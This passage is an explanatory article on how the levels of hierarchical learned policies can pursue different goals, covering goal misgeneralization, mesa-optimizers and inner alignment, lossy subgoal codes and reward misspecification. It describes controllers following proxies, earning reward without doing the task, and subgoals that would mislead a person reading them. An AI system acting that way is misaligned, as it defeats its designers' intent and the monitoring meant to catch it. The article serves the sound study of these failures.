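# Proxy misalignment between the levels of hierarchical learned policies

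## Two-level policies and how their levels can disagree

A hierarchical learned policy is a control system, usually for a robot or a game-playing agent, in which one learned part chooses what to achieve next and another part produces the actions. This split makes long tasks more manageable, but it also allows a failure in which neither part breaks down. The acting part may have learned to respond to a cue that accompanied the goal throughout training. When the cue no longer accompanies the goal, the acting part skilfully carries out something the plan didn't call for. Researchers have no settled name for this failure, but they have described closely related ones, such as goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained to pursue.

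### Policies, rewards and the two-level loop

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. The designer supplies a reward, a number that scores each step, and the training algorithm looks for a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the agent's goal this way. A value function estimates the sum of rewards still to come from a given situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures immediate performance, from value, which measures performance in the long run. For example, a robot halfway down the corridor to its charging station has received no reward yet, but its position has high value.

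Other policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Either way, the policy learns from a training distribution, which is the range of situations that occur in training and how often each one occurs. The policy extrapolates when it acts in situations outside that range.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits a policy into parts. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes a general scheme in which each sub-policy in a library governs behaviour over a stretch of time, and another mechanism selects which one runs. In the two-level version, the higher level selects what to achieve and represents it as a subgoal, and the lower level, or controller, turns the current observation and the subgoal into actions. The higher level passes the lower level a subgoal code, which can be a target state, a vector or a sentence, and which may omit some of what the higher level represents.

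A lecture from a Stanford course on robot learning, Stanford's *Hierarchy in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the loop:

1. The higher level receives the observation and the overall task ("bake a cheesecake") and outputs a subgoal.
2. The lower level receives the observation and the subgoal and outputs an action.
3. The robot executes the action, and the lower level acts again on the new observation with the same subgoal.
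4. After a fixed number of steps, or once the subgoal appears complete, the higher level chooses again.

The higher level draws a subgoal $g_t \sim \pi_{HL}(\cdot \mid o_t, \text{task})$ and the lower level draws an action $a_t \sim \pi_{LL}(\cdot \mid o_t, g_t)$, where $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$. The architecture does not force the lower level to use $g_t$ as the higher level's plan requires. A controller that chooses its target from $o_t$ alone is still a valid $\pi_{LL}$.

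The levels usually learn from different signals too. In HIRO, the method that *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced, the higher level sets a new target state every $c$ steps and collects the reward from the environment, while the lower level receives an intrinsic reward that depends on the target. *MGHRL* (2019) has a similar design for simulated robots. The lower level gets at most $K$ attempts at a subgoal and receives 0 for reaching it and −1 otherwise, regardless of whether the overall task succeeds. The Stanford lecture points out that this creates a chicken-and-egg problem. The lower level should train on the subgoals that the higher level will send, and the higher level should train with the lower level it will direct, but neither exists at the start. The lecture recommends training them separately if necessary, then adapting at least one to the other's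 deficiencies.

### The blue crate

Suppose a warehouse robot has a planner as its higher level and a controller as its lower level. In every training episode, the planner output the subgoal "fetch the blue crate" and the crate was in bay 3. The controller learned to drive to bay 3 and lift whatever is there.

The intended feature is the property that the higher level represents and that the lower level ought to act on. In this example, it is which crate the planner requested. The proxy is a different property that matched the intended feature in training and that the lower level acts on instead. In this example, it is the crate's usual place. Suppose someone moves the blue crate from its usual place in bay 3 to bay 5. The planner still represents the blue crate as the target, but the controller drives smoothly to bay 3. This is a level mismatch, in which the lower level competently pursues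 something other than what the higher level represents as the goal.

Going to bay 3 is only one of the rules that fit the training episodes. A controller that goes to anything blue, whatever the request, would have done equally well. The table shows what both controllers do in five trials.

| Requested crate | Where the crates stand | Right bay | Controller that goes to bay 3 | Controller that goes to anything blue |
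|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Blue in 3, red in 1 (as in training) | 3 | Bay 3, right | Bay 3, right |
| Blue | Blue in 5, red in 1 | 5 | Bay 3, wrong | Bay 5, right |
| Red | Blue in 3, red in 1 | 1 | Bay 3, wrong | Bay 3, wrong |
| Red | Blue in 5, red in 1 | 1 | Bay 3, wrong | Bay 5, wrong |
| Red | Blue in 1, red in 3 (swapped) | 3 | Bay 3, right | Bay 1, wrong |

A separated trial is one in which the intended feature and the proxy call for different actions. Repeating the training arrangement never produces one, however often it is done. If the planner requests red while the blue crate stands in its usual place, both controllers fail, so the trial cannot tell them apart. If the crates are swapped and the planner requests red, the bay-3 controller passes by luck because the red crate is now in bay 3, even though both crates have moved and the request is new. A trial in which the planner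 requests blue and only the blue crate has moved is also easier to interpret. The controller was never trained on the word "red", so a failure on a red request might come from the unfamiliar subgoal.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, gave this distinction a formal statement. They call each layout of the environment a "level", a usage that has nothing to do with levels of a hierarchy. Write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in layout $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ for its return under the proxy goal $\tilde R$. A layout is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

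$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A layout is "possibly $C$-distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best achievable true return by more than $C$. The definitions are deliberately asymmetric because they concern only whether training in a layout ever penalises pursuit of the proxy. In non-distinguishing layouts it never does. The word "possibly" is needed because some policies can pursue the proxy without penalty even in the other layouts. For example, a robot that stops at bay 3 and then goes on to bay 5 satisfies the proxy and still delivers the crate.

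### Three failures that resemble a mismatch

The robot can also fail because the planner has the wrong plan: the customer ordered blue, the planner outputs "fetch the red crate", and the controller fetches it. The Stanford lecture points out that after such an error, if the higher level chooses at fixed intervals, the lower level may take wrong actions until the next choice. An experimenter can check for this by entering the correct subgoal by hand. The fault disappears if the planner caused it and persists if the controller is following a proxy.

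The overall reward may also be misspecified. Suppose the designers reward the robot for each crate it delivers, whatever the customer ordered. The planner learns to request the nearest crate and the controller brings it, so the two levels agree completely even when the customer ordered a different crate. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this case from goal misgeneralization, in which the system scores poorly on the reward its designers wrote. When the reward is misspecified, the system behaves badly while scoring well on it.

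Finally, the controller may lack the skill. It may set off for bay 5 but stall or drop the crate. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) contrast this kind of failure with goal misgeneralization, using an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost capability, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization, skilfully following that bot around the obstacles and accumulating negative reward.

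Telling incompetence from a wrong goal requires some account of what the system could have done. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if someone can tune it to do the task well quickly, relative to learning the task from scratch. By that standard, a crate controller that fetches from bay 5 after a handful of extra training episodes was already capable of doing so before them.

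### From designer and system to two parts of one system

In Langosco and colleagues' informal definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new environment earns low reward because it keeps acting capably but appears to optimize a reward $R'$ different from the intended reward $R$. Their formal version compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of one run. On the "agent" explanation, the run comes from something pursuing a reward; on the "device" explanation, it comes from a fixed rule with no goal behind it. Averaging over the candidate rewards and the candidate rules, each weighted by a prior $\eta$, gives

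$$p_{agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{agt}(R), \qquad p_{dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{dev}(d).$$

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and $p_{agt}(\tau) > p_{dev}(\tau)$ holds on average over its runs. This means the agent fails, and its behaviour looks more like pursuing some goal than like a broken routine.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a grid world small enough for them to compute both sums. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that reliably walked to the goal's former location was an agent. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when started elsewhere. They concede that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

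Shah and colleagues' definition applies to any kind of learning and does not require the model to represent any goal internally. It adds the condition that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting.

Both definitions measure the whole system against what its designers wanted. The standard for a level mismatch is instead internal to the system. Let $R_g$ be a reward for achieving what the higher level represents when it issues subgoal $g$. The lower level shows a mismatch when, on separated trials, its behaviour scores low on $R_g$ but is still consistent with competently pursuing something else.

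Level mismatch and goal misgeneralization are therefore independent of each other. Suppose the customer ordered blue and the planner mistakenly requests red, but the controller has learned to drive to bay 3 and brings back the blue crate from there. The levels disagree, yet the overall reward is high. Now suppose the planner itself has learned the proxy and outputs "go to bay 3". The levels agree, but the robot comes back with nothing.

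An observer can infer a behavioural goal from behaviour alone, but a claim of level mismatch also requires evidence of what the higher level represents. If the subgoal is a sentence, a person can read it, although a written plan may not reflect everything that drives the system. If the subgoal is encoded in a network's activations, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on those activations to test whether a piece of information can be read from them.

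One advantage of a two-level policy is that the planner's subgoal is available while the robot runs, whereas the designer's intentions are not. A monitor, meaning a process that watches the lower level, can therefore compare that level's behaviour with the subgoal and raise an alarm when the behaviour departs from the plan.

However, the formalism does not neatly fit two-level policies. Langosco and colleagues note that multi-agent systems do not fit naturally into their division between agents and devices, and a planner whose controller departs from its instructions is close to being a multi-agent system.

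### Origins in alignment theory

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) is the standard statement of the worry that training on one objective can produce a system that pursues another. A training algorithm, which the paper calls the base optimizer, searches for a network that does well on a base objective such as reward. The network it finds may itself be an optimizer that searches through possible plans for those that score high on its own objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, while the outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers wanted.

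The gap can open because training selects on behaviour. With $\theta$ for the network's parameters,

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big(O_{base}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big(O_{mesa}(\pi\mid\theta)\big).$$

The mesa-objective $O_{mesa}$ affects selection only through the policy it produces, so the base optimizer can't distinguish two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour in training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a maze agent that earns reward for reaching doors, all of which are red in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the doors or for anything red.

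The selection argument applies directly to a controller that saw the blue crate only in bay 3, but the rest applies less well. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for a whole network that runs an optimization process, and they warn that it does not mean a subsystem or subagent. The mismatch they describe is between a training objective and the network that training produces, and that objective no longer influences the network's output once training ends. A planner and its controller, by contrast, operate together at run time. The bay-3 controller can also go to the wrong place without searching over plans. Langosco and colleagues similarly note that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization.

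Hubinger and colleagues considered a base optimizer that searches its own products for hidden problems, and noted that building one might require a third optimizer, "which might result in the same problem at this second layer". Their argument also appeared on the AI Alignment Forum as *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019). Wei Dai quoted the remark in a comment there and asked whether existing proposals already addressed it.

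In the forum post *Alignment Problems All the Way Down*, Barnett argues that misalignment could repeat at further levels. A mesa-optimizer might create another optimizer while it runs, and nothing guarantees that the new one inherits its creator's objective. In his maze example, designers reward an agent for reaching the exit, which is always at position (10, 10). The agent learns to aim for (10, 10) and builds a route-finder that maximizes distance from the starting corner. Each objective is a proxy for the one above it, and Barnett compares the drift to a game of telephone.

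Barnett thought the danger was greatest at moderate competence, where a system can build another optimizer but cannot keep it aligned, and concluded that designers should avoid mesa-optimizers altogether. Commenters objected that models without learned optimization would be too weak to compete. In a 2023 note at the top of the post, Barnett called it "pretty confused and confusing" and withdrew the recommendation. His chain of proxies is still the closest theoretical analogue to a mismatch between levels. In his account, however, the upper optimizer builds the lower one, while in most hierarchical policies human designers train both.

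Jan Kulveit makes a more general complaint in *Hierarchical Agency*, a conversation with the language model Claude that he edited for publication. He observes that agents often consist of other agents, as corporations consist of departments and departments of people, and claims that AI safety lacks a good mathematical formalism for such systems. He wants one that uses the same type of object at every layer, can express conflict between layers, and represents goals and beliefs as well as actions. He compares the formalism he wants to game theory, which gave a common mathematics to scattered intuitions about conflict and cooperation.

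Such a formalism might supply what the division into agents and devices cannot. In Kulveit's scheme the larger agent contains the smaller ones, so the robot would be the superagent, with the planner and controller as two of its parts. The formalism would not describe the planner as being in charge of the controller.

None of these works reports an experiment on level mismatch. Hubinger and colleagues reason from toy cases and Barnett reasons from stories, while Kulveit describes a theory he would like to see.

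### How literal the hierarchy is

The experimental evidence comes from systems that fit the two-level picture to very different degrees.

In an explicit hierarchy, the system produces a distinct subgoal before acting. Examples include subgoal-based reinforcement learners such as HIRO and robots that write out a plan in text before moving. The subgoal and the action can come from two separate policies or, in a chain-of-thought design, from one policy that outputs the subgoal and then the action. The Stanford lecture describes both designs and reports no conclusive comparison between them so far. An experimenter can read the higher level's subgoal and check whether the lower level carried it out.

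A functional hierarchy has a division of labour but no such message. Vision-language-action models are robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to movements. In many of them, a pretrained language-and-vision backbone feeds its activations to an action module. The backbone can encode which object the instruction names while the movements follow the usual layout of the scene, much as in the crate case. But "higher level" here is an analyst's description of what the backbone does. The Stanford lecture cautions that training everything end to end, with a learned internal code for the goal, produces a flat policy. Its slides list π0.5, GR00T N1, Helix and Gemini Robotics as hierarchical robot systems, but we can't tell from that label alone whether a readable subgoal passes between their parts.

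The actor-critic agent, common in game-playing research, is the loosest case of a two-level policy. The critic estimates value, and the actor uses those estimates to learn which actions to take. In the game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies, a mismatch they called actor-critic inconsistency. The two parts favor different outcomes, but the critic sets no subgoals for the actor to depart from, and after training the actor can play without it.

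## What the subgoal passed between levels can leave out

In an explicit hierarchy, the controller receives information about the plan only through the subgoal code. Suppose the warehouse planner represents "the blue crate in bay 5" but sends only the distance to it, 12 metres. If the red crate in bay 1 is also 12 metres away, the controller receives the same message for both crates. However well it drives, it must choose between them on some other basis. A proxy can enter a two-level policy this way even though the higher level represents the intended feature, because the subgoal code drops that feature and the controller can act only on what remains.

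Such a code can arise when a system learns it for one job and then uses it for another, though few designers would choose it.

### A code that keeps distance and loses direction

*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system that does this. The system, Hierarchical Implicit Q-Learning, learns to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, with no further trial and error. It first trains a value function $V(s,g)$ for reaching goal $g$ from state $s$. Each step before reaching the goal earns a reward of −1, so the value in effect measures how many steps remain. The value function includes an encoder $\phi$ that compresses the goal into a short vector, which HIQL reuses as the subgoal code. The higher level predicts the code of a state $k$ steps ahead, and the controller uses that code and the current state to choose an action.

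Park and colleagues used two levels because value estimates for distant goals are noisy. They illustrated this with an agent that moves left or right along a line, where the noise grows in proportion to the distance to the goal. If the goal is 100 steps away and the noise is 10% of the value, their formulas imply that a single-level policy steps the wrong way 44% of the time. With subgoals 10 steps away, a two-level policy goes the wrong way at most 16% of the time. The calculation assumes that the controller can tell which side its subgoal is on.

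Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, returned to the line to examine what happens when the controller receives a compressed code. The agent stands on an integer $s$ and moves to $s+1$ or $s-1$. The best achievable value depends only on the distance to the goal,

$$V^*(s,g) = -\frac{1-\gamma^{|s-g|}}{1-\gamma},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value can therefore be computed exactly from the signed difference $s-g$ or from the distance $|s-g|$.

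When the agent is at 7, the signed code is −1 for a goal at 8 and +1 for a goal at 6. The distance code is 1 for both, so the controller gets identical inputs even though the agent must step right to reach 8 and left to reach 6. Value training never penalises the encoder for giving both goals the same code.

This collapse depends on the encoder taking both the current state and the goal as input, as Hyeon and colleagues say HIQL's does. They prove that an encoder of the goal alone cannot give two different goals the same code if the exact value can be computed from that code at every state. When the agent is at one of the goals, the value must be zero for that goal and negative for the other, so their codes must differ. In practice, though, value functions are only approximately right, and designers have good reason to want codes relative to the current state, because "three steps to the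 left" is more compact than a full set of coordinates.

### Modelling error and missing information

The example generalises. Let $S$, $G$ and $A$ be the state, the goal and the optimal action, treated as random variables, and let $Z=\phi(S,G)$ be the code. Hyeon and colleagues measure the controller's error by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimal action probabilities and the controller's own, which is zero only when the two agree:

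$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(P(A\mid S,G)\,\|\,\pi^{\ell}(A\mid S,Z)\big)\big].$$

Between these two distributions lies a third, $P(A\mid S,Z)$, the best possible prediction of the optimal action from the state and the code. Inserting it splits the logarithm inside the divergence in two:

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid s,g)}{\pi^{\ell}(a\mid s,z)} = \log\frac{P(a\mid s,g)}{P(a\mid s,z)} + \log\frac{P(a\mid s,z)}{\pi^{\ell}(a\mid s,z)}.$$

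Averaging both parts gives

$$\mathcal{R} = \underbrace{I(A;G\mid S,Z)}_{\text{representation error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(P(A\mid S,Z)\,\|\,\pi^{\ell}(A\mid S,Z)\big)\big]}_{\text{modelling error}}.$$

The conditional mutual information $I(A;G\mid S,Z)$ measures how much information the full goal $G$ adds about the right action $A$ when the state $S$ and the code $Z$ are already known. A code is action-sufficient if this quantity is zero. It is value-sufficient if $I(V;G\mid S,Z)=0$, which means that the value $V$ can be computed from the state and the code.

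The representation error depends only on the encoder and on how often each situation occurs, so improving the controller $\pi^{\ell}$ cannot remove it. Extra demonstrations, a larger network or longer training can bring $\pi^{\ell}$ closer to $P(A\mid S,Z)$, but this reduces only the modelling error, at best to zero. HIQL freezes its encoder before training the two policies, so that training cannot restore information already missing from the code.

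In the example, suppose the goals at 8 and 6 are equally likely. Given the state and the distance code, the correct action is left or right with probability one half each, so $H(A\mid S,Z)=1$ bit, where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Once the goal is known, $H(A\mid S,G)=0$. The missing information is the difference, 1 bit, and the controller can do no better than guess. With the signed code, both entropies are zero and no information is missing. This calculation assumes a controller without memory. One with memory could step right, then turn back if the distance had grown from 1 to 2.

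Hyeon and colleagues prove that the information missing from a value-sufficient code equals $I(A;G\mid S,V) - I(A;Z\mid S,V)$. The first term measures how far goals of equal value differ in the actions they require, and the second measures how much of that difference the code happens to preserve. On the line, the first term is 1 bit, of which the distance code preserves none and the signed code preserves all.

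### From an omission to a proxy

A controller that tosses a coin isn't competently pursuing anything, so an omission alone does not produce a level mismatch. But it can produce one when some goals are more common than others in the training data. Hyeon and colleagues show that the best prediction from a lossy code is an average of the optimal actions for all the goals that share the code, weighted by each goal's probability. If nine in ten training goals lay to the right, the best controller assigns probability 0.9 to stepping right. If it always executes its most probable action, it will head competently to the right every time, whichever goal the higher level has chosen.

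Lopsided data also make the omission look smaller. With nine goals in ten on the right, the missing information falls from 1 bit to

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

If every goal lay to the right, it would be zero, and the distance code would count as action-sufficient. Similarly, as long as the crate robot's blue crate always stands in bay 3, a code that omits both the colour and the bay loses nothing the controller needs. The loss appears only when someone moves the crate. Sufficiency therefore depends on both the code and the range of situations in which it is used. Hyeon and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their theory assumes access to the true distribution, which recorded data may cover poorly.

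A monitor that compared the robot's behaviour only with the code would not help either, because the robot would satisfy the code "12 metres" whichever crate it fetched.

### Exact measurements in a small world

To measure these quantities without estimation error, Hyeon and colleagues built Discrete Cube, a 4 × 4 grid with an agent, a red cube and a blue cube. A goal names one of the cubes and the square where it should end up. The grid is small enough to compute the best value and the best actions for each of 120,960 combinations of state and goal. They compared four hand-designed codes:

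| Code | What it contains | Missing information about value | Missing information about action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Target cube, gripper status, directions and distances | 0 | 0 |
| Signs | Target cube, gripper status, directions only | About 0.99 | About 0.0003 |
| Distances | Gripper status, distances only | 0 | About 0.08 |
| Value only | The optimal value | 0 | About 0.23 |

They also generated 2,000 random codes. For each code, an ideal controller acted on the best prediction available from the state and the code, which removed modelling error. Success was much more closely related to how much information the code left out about the action than to how much it left out about the value. Control succeeded with the signs code, even though that code is nearly useless for computing the value. Control was poor with the value-only code, which does not distinguish between goals of equal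 value.

The distances code is the closest to the crate case. It omits which cube is the target, so requests for the red cube and the blue cube can produce the same code. The value can still be computed exactly from it.

The grid shows that value-sufficient codes can fail because of what they omit. It can't show how often encoders trained in practice learn such codes, since the researchers chose the codes and the method for generating the random ones.

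### Perfect subgoals and two opposite diagnoses

An experimenter can replace the higher level with an oracle that always supplies a good subgoal, rather than entering correct subgoals by hand. If the subgoals still pass through a learned encoding, any remaining failure may come from the encoding, the controller, or both.

Hyeon and colleagues ran this test on OGBench tasks in which a simulated robot arm rearranges cubes. OGBench is a benchmark for learning to reach goals from recorded data. The oracle gave both controllers subgoals from optimal trajectories. One controller received them through HIQL's value-derived code, and the other through a code learned together with that controller. The controller that used the value-derived code succeeded markedly less often.

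To test whether a badly trained value function explained this, they checked how often the value rose between a state on an optimal trajectory and the state $k$ steps later. It usually rose, so the value function had learned the order of the states, but the controller that used its code still did badly.

An earlier oracle test suggested the opposite. In *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested HIQL on eight OGBench maze tasks, and it completed many of them less than 20% of the time. When they kept its controller but replaced the higher level with an oracle that gave the centre of the next maze cell on the shortest path, success rose to around 90%. Evidently the controller could reach nearby subgoals, but the higher level had been choosing bad ones. The two papers come from the same laboratory and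 share two authors, so the conflicting results are unlikely to reflect a difference in outlook between rival groups.

Ahn and colleagues traced the fault to value estimates over long distances. Far from the goal, the value function was often lower at a state further along the optimal path than at the current state. The higher level learns from differences between such values, which had the wrong sign in these cases. Their fix updates the value function over $n$ recorded steps at a time instead of one, which shortens the effective distance. In the largest maze for a simulated humanoid, with training data from long trajectories, the success rate rose from 12% to 92%.

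The tasks probably account for much of the disagreement. In the mazes, episode limits range from 1,000 to 4,000 steps, and a wrong choice of subgoal can send the agent down the wrong corridor. Ahn and colleagues also tried cube tasks with camera images, where the limits range from 200 to 1,000 steps. Their repair raised success on these only from 59% to 65% with two cubes and from 23% to 26% with three. Noisy long-range values were evidently not the main obstacle there, although this result doesn't identify what was.

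The subgoals also differ in what they must specify. A subgoal for reaching a neighbouring maze cell mostly needs to give a position, whereas one for advancing a cube task may need to specify which cube to move, where to put it and whether the gripper should be holding it. A ten-number code, the size that Hyeon and colleagues used, could therefore leave out more of the necessary information in the cube task.

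That explanation is an inference, and the maze results complicate it. In a corridor, the cells ahead and behind can be equally far away, like the goals at 8 and 6, yet HIQL's controller still navigated the mazes. The learned code must therefore have kept enough information about direction. Value training allows an encoder to discard direction but does not force it to. Settling the question would require running the oracle test on both kinds of task with both kinds of code.

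One result suggests that the two faults can occur together. Hyeon and colleagues included the multi-step value update in their system, with $n=5$ for tasks with four cubes. With the value-derived code, the system still succeeded only 1% of the time on clean data, and changing the code raised this to 28%.

### How much reward a code can cost

Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much reward a system can lose by passing subgoals through a compressed code. The same researchers had introduced HIRO. They write $\Psi(s,g)$ for the behaviour that the lower level produces over the next $c$ steps when it receives code $g$ in state $s$. The loss is the largest gap, over all starting states, between the best policy overall and the best policy that has to work through $\Psi$:

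$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\Psi)=\sup_{s}\big(V^{\pi^*}(s)-V^{\pi^*_{hier}}(s)\big).$$

The simplest version of their theorem has the higher level choose a code at every step. Suppose that for every state $s$ and action $a$ there is some code $h(s,a)$ that makes the lower level produce nearly the same effect as $a$. More precisely, suppose that

$$\sup_{s,a} D_{TV}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)\,\|\,P(s'\mid s,\Psi(s,h(s,a)))\big)\le\epsilon,$$

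where the total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Then

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\Psi)\le \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}R_{max}\,\epsilon,$$

where $R_{max}$ is the largest absolute reward. If some code reproduces the effect of every action exactly, the hierarchy loses nothing.

The bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ it equals $19{,}800\,R_{max}\,\epsilon$, but the values of two policies cannot differ by more than $2R_{max}/(1-\gamma)=200\,R_{max}$, so the bound is useful only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.01.

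When the higher level chooses a subgoal every $c$ steps, the theorem compares the state distributions after each of the $c$ steps. The weight is $w_k=1$ for each step before the last and $w_c=1/(1-\gamma)$ for the last, because everything later depends on the state the agent reaches then. The constant becomes $\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma^c}R_{max}\bar w$, where $\bar w=\sum_{k=1}^{c}\gamma^{k-1}w_k$.

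The result holds only under strong assumptions. The reward must depend only on the state, and the higher level must make the best possible use of the codes. The condition on $\epsilon$ must hold for every state and every behaviour that the lower level might be asked to produce. To turn the bound into a training objective for the encoder, Nachum and colleagues also added two log-probability terms to the lower level's usual objective, which is based on distance from the subgoal, and assumed that the lower level maximizes the new objective exactly. In practice they trained on samples of the agent's past experience, which cannot cover every state.

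The method nevertheless worked well in simulation. The tasks required a four-legged "ant" to navigate or push blocks. In most of them, the method's code was the only learned one to approach the performance of a hand-picked code, the agent's $x,y$ position. When the ant had to push a small block through a corridor, the learned code responded more to the block's position than to the ant's, which was appropriate because the reward depended mainly on the block.

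However, the guarantee only partly covers level mismatch. Nachum and colleagues treat a code as an identifier that the higher level uses to trigger a behaviour, and the bound does not require the code to describe that behaviour accurately. Suppose the subgoal "red" reliably sends the crate robot to bay 5, and the planner has learned to send "red" to get the blue crate stored there. The robot loses no reward, so the bound is satisfied, but a person reading the subgoals would be misled about every delivery.

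### Learning the code from the controller's objective

Hyeon and colleagues propose training the encoder jointly with the controller, on the task of predicting actions. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{act}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi^{\ell}(A\mid S,\phi(S,G))\big]=H(A\mid S,G)+\mathcal{R}.$$

The entropy term is fixed by the environment and the data, so reducing the loss reduces $\mathcal{R}$. Because modelling error cannot be negative, it follows that

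$$I(A;G\mid S,Z)\le \mathcal{L}_{act}-H(A\mid S,G).$$

If the encoder merges two goals that need different actions, the prediction loss goes up. A loss within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum therefore guarantees that the code is missing at most $\varepsilon$ of the information needed to choose actions. The encoder is needed only in training, when the recorded trajectory supplies the true goal. In operation, the higher level predicts the code directly.

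The proof assumes that the recorded actions are optimal. Real ones are not, so the training procedure gives more weight to actions that led to higher estimated value. The table gives success rates for the complete two-level system on the OGBench cube tasks, averaged over eight training runs. "Clean" data come from a near-optimal planner and "noisy" data from a planner with added randomness. The "full subgoal" column is for a system with no encoder, and the last column is for GCIQL, a policy without a hierarchy.

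| Task and data | Value-derived code | Full subgoal | Controller-derived code | No hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cubes, clean | 26% | 27% | 42% | 69% |
| 2 cubes, noisy | 25% | 24% | 29% | 13% |
| 3 cubes, clean | 16% | 23% | 41% | 30% |
| 3 cubes, noisy | 9% | 6% | 19% | 14% |
| 4 cubes, clean | 1% | Not reported | 28% | 1% |
| 4 cubes, noisy | 2% | Not reported | 8% | 0% |

The controller-derived code did better than the value-derived one in every row of the table, with the widest margins on clean data with three or four cubes. The advantage persisted with a more flexible type of policy. However, the single-level policy won easily on the simplest task, so a hierarchy was not justified everywhere.

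The results in the full-subgoal column are harder to explain by missing information alone. An uncompressed subgoal omits nothing, yet it performed about as badly as the value-derived code on three of the four tasks where both were tried. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant detail, which the higher level must also predict. A good code has to include what the controller needs while staying simple enough for the higher level to predict.

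In a follow-up measurement, the higher level predicted the oracle's subgoals with less error when the code was designed around the controller, despite the worry that such a code might be harder to predict. The squared error fell from 0.53 to 0.30 with two cubes and from 0.66 to 0.45 with three. Hyeon and colleagues warn that this result is not guaranteed in general, because predictability also depends on how smooth the code is and how the network is designed. Squared errors in two different codes are also hard to compare unless the codes have similar scales.

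If the improvement in prediction is real, the success rates are harder to interpret, because part of the gain may have come from better choices by the higher level. The oracle test removes those choices, so it is better evidence that the controller benefited. But it does not isolate the effect of the missing information, because joint training may also have reduced the modelling error by making the code easier for the controller to use. The researchers computed the two kinds of error separately only in Discrete Cube.

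A code learned from a different objective gives some support to their explanation. An action-value function scores each action separately in each state, so its encoder must retain differences between actions. Hyeon and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption about how the optimal policy breaks ties, a code sufficient for computing these scores is also action-sufficient. A code trained this way matched the controller-derived code at 42% with two cubes, but reached 32% with three, where the controller-derived code reached 41%.

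HIQL is an explicit hierarchy with a separate planner and controller, so it fits the two-level picture closely. However, these experiments measure only how often the system succeeded, so they don't show whether a failing controller went straight to the wrong cube or fumbled. It is also unclear how much the higher level represents beyond what it sends. It receives the final goal in full, but it predicts the subgoal's code directly and never produces the complete subgoal. Evidence that it represents the omitted feature would therefore have to come from its internal activations, for instance through a linear probe.

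The repair also does not protect against correlations in the recordings. If the blue crate was in bay 3 in every recording, the crate's identity never helped to predict an action, so an encoder trained on those actions can drop it. A complete code guarantees that the feature reaches the controller, but the controller may still ignore it, or earn its own reward by reaching the subgoal in a way that defeats the plan.

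## How the lower level's reward can miss the higher level's purpose

A controller can receive a complete subgoal and still fail to do what the plan needs. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns whatever behaviour earns its reward, so someone has to write a rule for when a subgoal counts as achieved. Suppose the warehouse planner outputs "bring the blue crate to the loading dock" and the rule checks only whether the gripper is at the dock. The controller then earns the full reward even if it arrives without the crate.

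Here the designers have written the proxy into the controller's reward. The intended feature is the blue crate's presence at the dock, and the proxy is the gripper's location. The controller's reward is misspecified, but the reward for the whole system may be exactly what the designers want, such as one point for each correct delivery, and the system scores badly on that. The fault can survive training if the gripper and the crate nearly always arrive together during training.

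### Why designers separate the two rewards

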